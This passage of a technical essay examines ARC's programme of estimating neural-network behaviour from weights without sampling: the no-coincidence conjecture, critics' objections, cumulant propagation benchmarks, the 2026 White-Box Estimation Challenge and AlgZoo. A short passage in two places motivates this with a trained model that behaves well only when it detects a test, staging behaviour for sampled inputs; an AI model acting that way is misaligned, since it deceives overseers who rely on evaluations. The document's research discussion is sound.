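Covariance propagation avoids this problem because its designer fixes the defaults in advance. Everyone who starts from the weights and the rule that every layer is normal calculates the same number, so it is reasonable to say the number is deduced from those premises. It is harder to say what counts as "mechanistic" in general, because ARC can't yet specify which defaults an estimator may use.

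### Errors that an estimator should not foresee

One possible restriction on defaults is that they should not produce errors the estimator could have predicted. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) calls this the principle of unpredictable errors. It comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which anyone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now.

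Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Before any digit is calculated, the best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which returns it to 90. All twenty digits add up to 78, so the first estimate was 12 too high, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the error without doing some of the calculations.

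Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. One formal version of the principle is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This means that the best guess about a later estimate is the present estimate. A second condition is that the error should be uncorrelated with any estimate already available. If the error tended to be high whenever another estimate was high, subtracting a multiple of that estimate would give a better answer.

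Whether a normal fit meets this standard depends on what else the estimator has calculated. In the small network, the third cumulant of the last neuron's input shows that 0.153 is probably too low. An estimator that had calculated this cumulant and ignored it would violate the principle, but one that had not calculated it might comply.

The principle also doesn't separate deduction from induction. The average of a random sample is unbiased, so its errors have no predictable direction either. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that Monte Carlo sampling fits their general definition of a heuristic estimator, so they added "deductive" as a restriction.

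The formal versions have problems of their own. Because the condition above refers to the estimator's guesses about its own output, a designer could satisfy it by treating such questions as a special case. Christiano, Hilton and their co-authors therefore tried requiring the average error to be zero over a known collection of problems. They tested this on two tasks:

- **Products of correlated normal variables.** The task was to estimate the average of such a product. They proved that finding a suitable linear estimator is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.
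- **The permanent of a matrix.** This is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. An estimator based on regression met the condition but sometimes gave negative answers for matrices of positive numbers, whose permanent is always positive.

They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and ARC left open how to formalise the principle.

### Whether every failed default has a reason

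Openness to revision is of little use if no argument exists that would change the estimate. Christiano and colleagues note that an estimator could avoid false certainty by waiting forever for a counterargument that nobody will find. ARC's defence of its defaults therefore depends on the no-coincidence principle, which Gowers proposed to explain why mathematicians believe things they can't prove.

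ARC's post *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses the digits of π as an example. Mathematicians expect each digit to appear 10% of the time, though nobody has proved it. Gowers's principle implies that if 3 made up 11% of the digits, there would be a reason, even if there were no proof.

A real example is Chebyshev's bias. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians explained this many decades later. The square of any odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers together split evenly between the two remainders, more of the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3.

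Hilton explains that we should judge how surprising an oddity is relative to the length of its description. About a thousand possibilities can be described in 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, around ten should be true by luck. The principle requires an explanation only when many more than that are true.

Much of the evidence for ARC's defaults is inductive. Christiano and colleagues reviewed Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated, from a random sample, that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard to protect them from bias. Success in observed cases is a reason to trust a particular calculation, but it doesn't turn that calculation into sampling. Wide random networks are an exception, because Wu and colleagues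 have proved accuracy for those with polynomial activation functions.

### The computational version

ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. It chose reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes 3n bits as input and outputs 3n bits. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

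With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have property P for simple reasons. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten ones.

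ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm V, which receives a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit; and
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

V only has to check that property P is plausible. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having P. Pointing out the unchanged bits should be enough for V to accept, even if the circuit does not have P.

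Unlike the matching sampling principle, this conjecture doesn't contain the word "mechanistic". An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, and ARC abandoned it partly because V could succeed by testing a few random inputs. Testing a few random inputs doesn't work in the final version when n is large, because in a typical circuit only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs violates P. ARC accepts that a cleverer sampling method might still satisfy the conjecture, and that π might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. So proving the conjecture would not be enough to show that surprising behaviour always has a structural explanation.

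The conjecture appears to still be open. If its 99% were raised to 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true claim that no input has some easily checked property has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, ARC's conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture more powerful if true, but also gives critics more ways to attack it.

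The evidence so far is slight. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small circuits that had property P, the structure responsible was obvious. In informal notes titled *refuting NCP*, Westover expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems but not in general. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have property P by pure luck. So the main way to test the conjecture is to try to refute it. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction.

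### Objections to the definition and to the plan

Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC for over a year, questions in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* whether the principle holds even in mathematics, calling it dubious but at least somewhat plausible. His most worrying case is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues found no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

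This objection affects the definition as well as the plan. ARC defends unchecked defaults by claiming that some argument can correct them when they fail. If certain regularities have no such argument, then in those cases ARC can't tell a default that hasn't been corrected yet from a plain mistake.

The lack of a formal language for heuristic arguments also affects the definition. Matolcsi points out that heuristic arguments, unlike proofs, have never had one, and he thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders soon asked him what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and that he couldn't answer.

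Another former critic, who spent about three months at ARC, at first thought the idea rested on a confusion. Independence assumptions often work in both number theory and statistics, but the critic saw no reason to expect a single theory to combine them with logic. The no-coincidence principle changed the critic's mind. A circuit might always output 0 because its last step depends on a theorem, or it might almost never output all zeros because part of it acts like a random scrambler. A full account of surprising circuits would therefore need both proofs and statistical models.

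The critic still had two reservations. The first is that no presumption of independence is privileged, so someone has to justify treating a particular piece of a circuit as random. The conflicting estimates for Hamiltonian cycles illustrate this problem, which bears on the definition. The second is that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will almost certainly fail, because some truths are unprovable and cryptography can hide the reasons for a circuit's behaviour. This limits how widely ARC's methods could apply, but doesn't affect whether a calculation that works is deductive.

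Matolcsi's greatest worry, which he calls empirical regularities, applies to both the definition and the plan. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of facts about the world described in its training text, and nobody can derive the 2008 election by analyzing the network. An explanation must therefore take some facts as given. But if it may also assume that the model behaves well when asked, it explains nothing that matters for safety.

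In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a clearer definition, though it makes the task harder. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take only facts about the data as given. It had once expected to accept facts such as the value of a queen in chess without explanation. Now it wants to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games.

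Other objections concern only feasibility. Matolcsi worries that a search for explanations could waste effort. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both, the search might end up rediscovering Newton's theory. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC named finding sufficiently specific explanations as the natural candidate for its main technical risk. Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan succeeds at about 0%, and says that people at ARC usually put it at 10–20%. Even if he is right, covariance propagation could still be a deductive method for the networks it handles.

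### A normal fit compared with a random sample

Sampling looks more deductive than a normal fit if the two are judged only by their guarantees. Its σ²/N error formula is a theorem, while covariance propagation has no comparable guarantee for an arbitrary network. Christiano and colleagues concede that seeing a circuit output 1 on a thousand random inputs is "much more convincing" than a heuristic argument that it nearly always outputs 1. The heuristic argument may have overlooked something important, whereas a large random sample would almost certainly reveal a large error.

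People who sample assume that unseen inputs resemble the seen ones, and random selection makes that assumption reliable. People who drop a third cumulant assume instead that any three-way dependence is small enough to ignore, and they have no random selection to support this.

The methods also differ in kind because they reason in different directions. Christiano and colleagues compare them to reasoning about causes and effects. A circuit's definition determines facts about its structure, and those facts determine its outputs. Fitting a normal distribution works forwards from the definition, while sampling works backwards from the outputs to the existence of some unidentified cause. A false assumption makes forward reasoning less accurate but doesn't make it backward reasoning.

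The direction of the reasoning affects how one can correct an error. Covariance propagation errs because it leaves out particular quantities, such as the third cumulant, which one can calculate from the weights. The error in a random sample's estimate depends on which inputs happened to be drawn, and the usual remedy is to draw more.

The calculation in a normal fit is deductive given its default assumptions, which need separate support. An unchecked assumption therefore does not by itself make the fit inductive, but "deductive" is too strong if it suggests logical certainty.

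This matters for ARC's hope of catching deceptive models. Avoiding samples means not relying on behaviour the model may have staged, but a Gaussian fit could still miss dangerous behaviour that depends on relationships the fit discards. Catching that behaviour is possible only if advice describing those relationships exists and someone can find it.

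## Whether sample-free estimators are more accurate than sampling

Estimates calculated from the weights are far more accurate than simple Monte Carlo on some networks and less accurate on others. Cumulant propagation is more accurate on wide, shallow networks with random weights. In the first phase of a 2026 contest on much deeper random networks, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. On trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has struggled even with a 432-parameter model.

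### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues study networks whose width grows while their depth stays fixed. One run of a network with n neurons per layer takes about n² operations, and a squared error of ε² requires about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε². They prove that the compressed form of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling.

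When the algorithm keeps cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks like 1/n^K. From the third order up, the compressed form takes about n^K operations. Sampling needs n^K runs of n² operations each to match that error, so the algorithm uses about n² times fewer operations at exactly these accuracies. Slightly more accuracy requires the next order, which takes n times as many operations, so the guaranteed reduction is only a factor of n.

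The n/ε² result covers squared errors of about 1/n² or less. At width 256, sampling reaches that error with roughly 65,000 runs. For looser tolerances, Wu and colleagues prove only that the uncompressed algorithm matches sampling. Both results ignore constant factors, so they guarantee an advantage only at some large enough, unspecified width.

### Results at width 256

The experiments are more informative about networks of ordinary size. The algorithm is exact for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the compressed versions beat simple Monte Carlo by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor is roughly 10 to 100. The best algorithms stay ahead of sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reach the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight hidden layers, they fall behind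 sampling once K reaches 4.

Results were similar for two other activation functions: GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1.

### Rare events

The advantage over simple Monte Carlo grows as events become rarer. Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with sampling that used 5,695 runs of the network, which took about the same amount of computation.

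Sampling on this budget is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. It beat every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700. At small enough probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

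Two other methods help explain the result. Both fitted a normal distribution to the last neuron's input, one using a mean and variance measured on sampled runs and the other using a mean and variance derived from the weights. They did about equally well, so the source of the mean and variance hardly mattered. Most of the error came from leaving out the higher cumulants.

The other method also measured the third cumulant on sampled runs, then used the same final formula as cumulant propagation. It was more accurate than the normal fit but less accurate than cumulant propagation. Since it shares its last step with cumulant propagation, the difference between those two must come from how they obtained the cumulants. This is good evidence that calculating from the weights can be more accurate than measuring on a sample.

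The comparison did not include importance sampling, which performed best in the 2024 study of rare outputs in small language models. So the experiment doesn't show that cumulant propagation would beat a sampler designed for rare events.

### Depth, narrow networks and running time

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Their measurements roughly agree. At K = 3, doubling the depth multiplies the error by about eight, whereas sampling's error on this scale doesn't grow with depth. The compressed algorithm's operation count also grows with the square of the depth, while the operation count of a single run grows linearly.

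They believe it's possible to develop a sample-free algorithm whose error doesn't increase with depth, but they don't have one. They also don't know whether any such algorithm can match sampling on a narrow network as the required error shrinks towards zero.

On B200 graphics processors, cumulant propagation still beat sampling in running time with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than when measured by operation count. The Alignment Research Center says it often loses to sampling in running time. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker performance largely to a small share of the operations that run slowly in plain Python.

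Another reason is that the program does redundant work, which the counts leave out. A table of cumulants contains each value several times, because the order of the neurons doesn't matter, but the counts assume a program that calculates each value once. In the basic algorithm's largest step for fourth-order cumulants, the counts include only about 5/32 of the arithmetic the program performs. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap. Until someone writes it, the hundredfold saving applies to the counted arithmetic, not to running time.

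### Other random problems

ARC's work on expectations of random products extends the approach beyond MLPs. Many estimation problems involve finding the average of a product. For example, a logical formula made of several clauses is true when every clause is true. If each clause contributes a factor of 1 when true and 0 when false, the average product over random inputs is the probability that the formula is true. If each clause involves three variables and fails on one of their eight settings, presuming the clauses are independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^m for m clauses. This is inexact when clauses share variables, so the estimator has to correct for the dependence between them.

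ARC reports methods competitive with sampling for random formulas of this kind. It also reports competitive methods for estimating the probability that a random input satisfies many linear inequalities at once, which is also the probability that every neuron in a ReLU layer is active. These results make it less likely that the success on MLPs is specific to one architecture. However, the problems are still random, so no process has selected their structure.

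### A contest on deeper networks

In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contestant's program receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns an estimate of every neuron's average activation. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, scores only the last layer. The score is that layer's mean squared error, multiplied by a factor that rewards programs for using less than the full budget, and lower scores are better. If a program exceeds the budget on some network, its estimates for that network are replaced with zeros.

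A warm-up round used eight layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times as deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) changed the shape again:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Budget per network, in FLOPs | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
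| Runs that the budget allows | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Contestants may use sampling, calculation from the weights or a mixture of the two. In Phase 2, they must do all their arithmetic through a library that counts operations, which rules out the outside code that Phase 1 allowed.

Most of the prize money depends only on score. In Phase 2, the entries with the three best scores win $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the remaining $20,000, and $10,000 in Phase 1, for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC says it will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, and it intends to choose the one in which new "mechanistic" ideas improved performance most over known methods. A deductive method with a poor score is therefore unlikely to win this prize, and so is a sampler with an excellent score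 but no new idea about structure.

When ARC announced the contest, it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely. It added that people should use whichever methods perform best.

### How the Phase 1 entries worked

Phase 1 gave no support to ARC's expectation. AIcrowd reported that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

AIcrowd appears to have named no winners for either phase by early October 2026. When it opened Phase 2, it was still rerunning the Phase 1 entries on networks that contestants hadn't seen. Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026, and a contestant's post on AIcrowd's forum says winners will be announced on 15 November. The discussion of individual entries below therefore relies on public scores and contestants' write-ups.

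These write-ups are a biased sample. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one contestant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. The census suggests this is because contestants competing for the score prizes benefit from keeping their methods secret.

The most direct comparison comes from Team Puffi, which entered both kinds of method. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* presents one entry as mechanistic and another as an attempt at a high score. The high-scoring entry runs each network on 66,048 fixed inputs, the same kind of point set that skye_nygaard used. The leading public entry, by the contestant ednacob, has no write-up.

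| Entry | Method | Last-layer squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Team Puffi, high-scoring entry | Fixed inputs, corrected using the weights | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed inputs | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Simple Monte Carlo | Random inputs | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Modified cumulant propagation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

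The mechanistic entry had about four times the squared error of simple Monte Carlo, but it improved considerably on ARC's published algorithm. Third-order cumulant propagation would take roughly twice the Phase 1 budget, and fourth-order hundreds of times the budget, by Wu and colleagues' operation counts. Team Puffi replaced the full fourth-order table with a compressed version built from at most four patterns of covariance. On 30 test networks, the resulting algorithm had 77% less error than the third-order algorithm and 48% less than the fourth-order one, but almost eight times the error of the fixed inputs.

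Other contestants had similar experiences. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a team whose first method, calculating full covariances, scored worse than simple Monte Carlo. The team then switched to a sampler with standard refinements, which scored 23 times better. Several others settled on fixed inputs, including skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*. Fixed inputs did not guarantee a top place, however. *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling* reports that its own fixed-input entry was 47th.

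Calculation from the weights was still useful as an aid to sampling. Team Puffi's high-scoring entry calculates averages through the first nine layers and uses the gap between these and the sampled averages to correct its final estimate. This is close to a control variate, although it isn't strictly unbiased. The correction cut the error by about 18% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

ednacob's entry leaves the most important question open. Its error is about five times lower than those of the fixed-input entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* points out that this is lower than a contestant's theorem allows, on average over idealised random networks, for any fixed set of 66,048 inputs with non-negative weights. The entry may choose or weight its inputs differently for each network, or it may do something else entirely. Until its method is public, nobody outside can say how far the leading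 Phase 1 entry relied on sampling.

One experiment suggests that improving covariance propagation alone would not have achieved the best score. The contestant trim_qewas gave an estimator the true mean and covariance at every layer, which no real entry could know. Its score would have been about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, three times ednacob's. With 32 layers, the information a normal distribution leaves out is too important to ignore.

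### Why the shape of the network matters

AIcrowd says it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error law holds, this reduces covariance propagation's squared error by a factor of 64. The budget still allows about 65,000 runs, so sampling does not become more accurate.

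The census's author, jamesrahenry, gave a calculated baseline and simple Monte Carlo the same amount of compute and compared their accuracy on networks of different shapes. At width 64, sampling became more accurate than the calculation at some depth below 24 layers. At width 1,024, it did so only at 48 layers or more. The two were almost equally accurate at the Phase 1 shape, 256 by 32.

That comparison gave the sampler only about 512 runs at width 256, because covariance propagation takes little compute. The contest budget allows more than a hundred times as many. Extra runs make sampling more accurate, but extra compute doesn't change covariance propagation's estimate. Covariance propagation is therefore less accurate than sampling at the full Phase 1 budget, though the two were equally accurate at the smaller one. At the Phase 2 size, third-order cumulant propagation in its published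 form would take about four times the budget, so contestants will again need to compress it or combine a calculation that uses less compute with sampling.

Changing the networks this way is reasonable for a research contest, and AIcrowd is open about the reason. But a win for cumulant methods in Phase 2 would mostly confirm what Wu and colleagues already showed about width. It would provide little evidence about depth, although AIcrowd expects 16 layers to remain a challenge.

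Phase 1 also does not refute the matching sampling principle. The principle is that a suitable estimator exists, and contestants may not have found it. ARC's prediction for the contest was likewise about the best possible algorithms, and ARC acknowledged in its announcement that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Phase 1 is therefore better evidence about the methods people had in 2026 than about the best possible ones.

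### Trained networks

All of these results depend on random weights, for which the largest departures from a normal distribution are in the low-order cumulants. The Alignment Research Center says that particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, which proves a statement for a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are the first case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a procedure that revises the advice after each training update, so that the advice specifies which higher-order departures the estimator should follow. ARC does not have this procedure and expects finding it to be much harder than handling the first case.

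One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The advice would specify that distribution, and the estimator would treat the rest as noise. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, then use the result. A short description of the weights would not help the estimator with the scrambled values.

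Some evidence comes from networks that are at least partly trained. Training a small network on calculated losses worked slightly less well than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest this is partly because random errors in sampled losses tend to cancel over many training steps, whereas the consistent bias in a calculated loss doesn't. They also cite Fischer and colleagues, who had earlier trained small models on images of handwritten digits by propagating means and covariances. So normal approximations can be good enough to train a small network, but neither experiment shows that they estimate a trained network's loss better than sampling does.

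### AlgZoo and full understanding

AlgZoo is ARC's collection of very small trained networks, meant as test cases for attempts to understand a network completely. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time.

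According to the post that introduced the collection, ARC holds that explaining a network trained to minimise some loss amounts to estimating that loss mechanistically. For a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, an explanation has to derive the network's accuracy from its weights. A good one would show why the weights usually pick out the right number and how often they fail.

For practical purposes, ARC compares the squared error of these estimates with that of sampling at the same compute. To decide whether it fully understands a network, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and ten such independent events have ten.

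The total is the surprise left in the network's performance given the explanation, plus the surprise in the explanation itself. Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. If each answer looks like a coin toss, the performance carries 20 bits of surprise. Suppose someone then notices that two weights have the same sign, and that this alone makes all 20 answers correct. The matching signs are a one-bit coincidence and nothing else needs explaining, so the total falls from 20 bits to one.

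ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the amount of selection that produced the network. Keeping the better of two random networks is one bit of selection, which is enough to account for the matching signs. Training usually involves far more selection, so a full explanation of a trained network may contain many coincidences, as long as training can account for them.

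Sampling doesn't help with this test. A million runs can measure a network's accuracy to within 0.05 percentage points, but adding that measurement to the explanation as a bare fact only moves the surprise from one part of the total to the other. Sampling can therefore have a lower squared error than a sample-free estimator without explaining the network's accuracy.

The largest AlgZoo network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a recurrent network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, which takes ten numbers as input, but failed to understand it fully. It has challenged others to produce a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy that is as good as a sampling estimate using the same compute. In announcing the contest, ARC again said that good white-box estimates are difficult for trained networks, even tiny ones.

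Wu and colleagues' main test network has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the recurrent network on which ARC failed. Cumulant propagation succeeds on the larger network because its weights are random and have simple statistics, so the estimator can ignore most of the details. A trained network may depend on those details. Beating sampling on a large random network is therefore weak evidence that an estimator would do so on a trained network of any size.

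### Why winning does not settle the definition

If a mechanistic estimator were defined as one that beats sampling, the label would depend on more than how the estimator works. Third-order cumulant propagation would be mechanistic on a network with two hidden layers but might not be on one with 32, although it does the same calculation on both. It could also lose the label if someone invented a better sampler or wrote slower code for the propagation.

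In one experiment, Wu and colleagues removed two refinements from their algorithm: the separate treatment of cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, and the extra number kept when K is odd. The reduced version is still mechanistic by ARC's standard, since it calculates everything from the weights and never runs the network. But unlike the full version, it can't compete with sampling, and its error stops shrinking as the network gets wider.

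Accuracy was still a useful research goal. ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022, but says it discovered these refinements only after it set out to beat sampling. The contest similarly led Team Puffi to improve the algorithm substantially, though the team did not win.

A method can be accurate without being deductive. The entries with fixed inputs beat cumulant propagation in Phase 1, but they generalise from 66,048 inputs to all others.

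Some entries are difficult to classify. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry contains coefficients that the team fitted on 160 public networks. Another contestant, keenanpepper, trained an estimator on 499,000 random networks. Neither method runs the network it has to estimate, but both assume that this network resembles the ones used for fitting. Winer's rule appears to forbid that assumption, because it generalises from seen cases to an unseen one. Team Puffi defends the fitting by pointing to physics, where researchers sometimes summarise a complicated process in a few coefficients. Whether that defence succeeds depends on what "mechanistic" means, not on how well either entry scored.

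For GELU and tanh, Wu and colleagues approximate averages over a single normal variable by evaluating a function at 100 fixed points. They concede in a footnote that this is arguably not sample-free, "and hence not a 'mechanistic' way" to calculate the average, and leave the issue to future work. The approximation is accurate, but even perfect accuracy would not settle whether the method is mechanistic.

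Accuracy on random networks also doesn't show whether deductive methods address ARC's main safety reason for wanting them, which is that a trained model might behave well only when it detects a test. A network with random weights has no such strategy, so its behaviour on sampled inputs is representative of its behaviour on the rest. To test whether deduction helps against deception, researchers would need trained networks that behave differently under test, and estimators that work on those networks.
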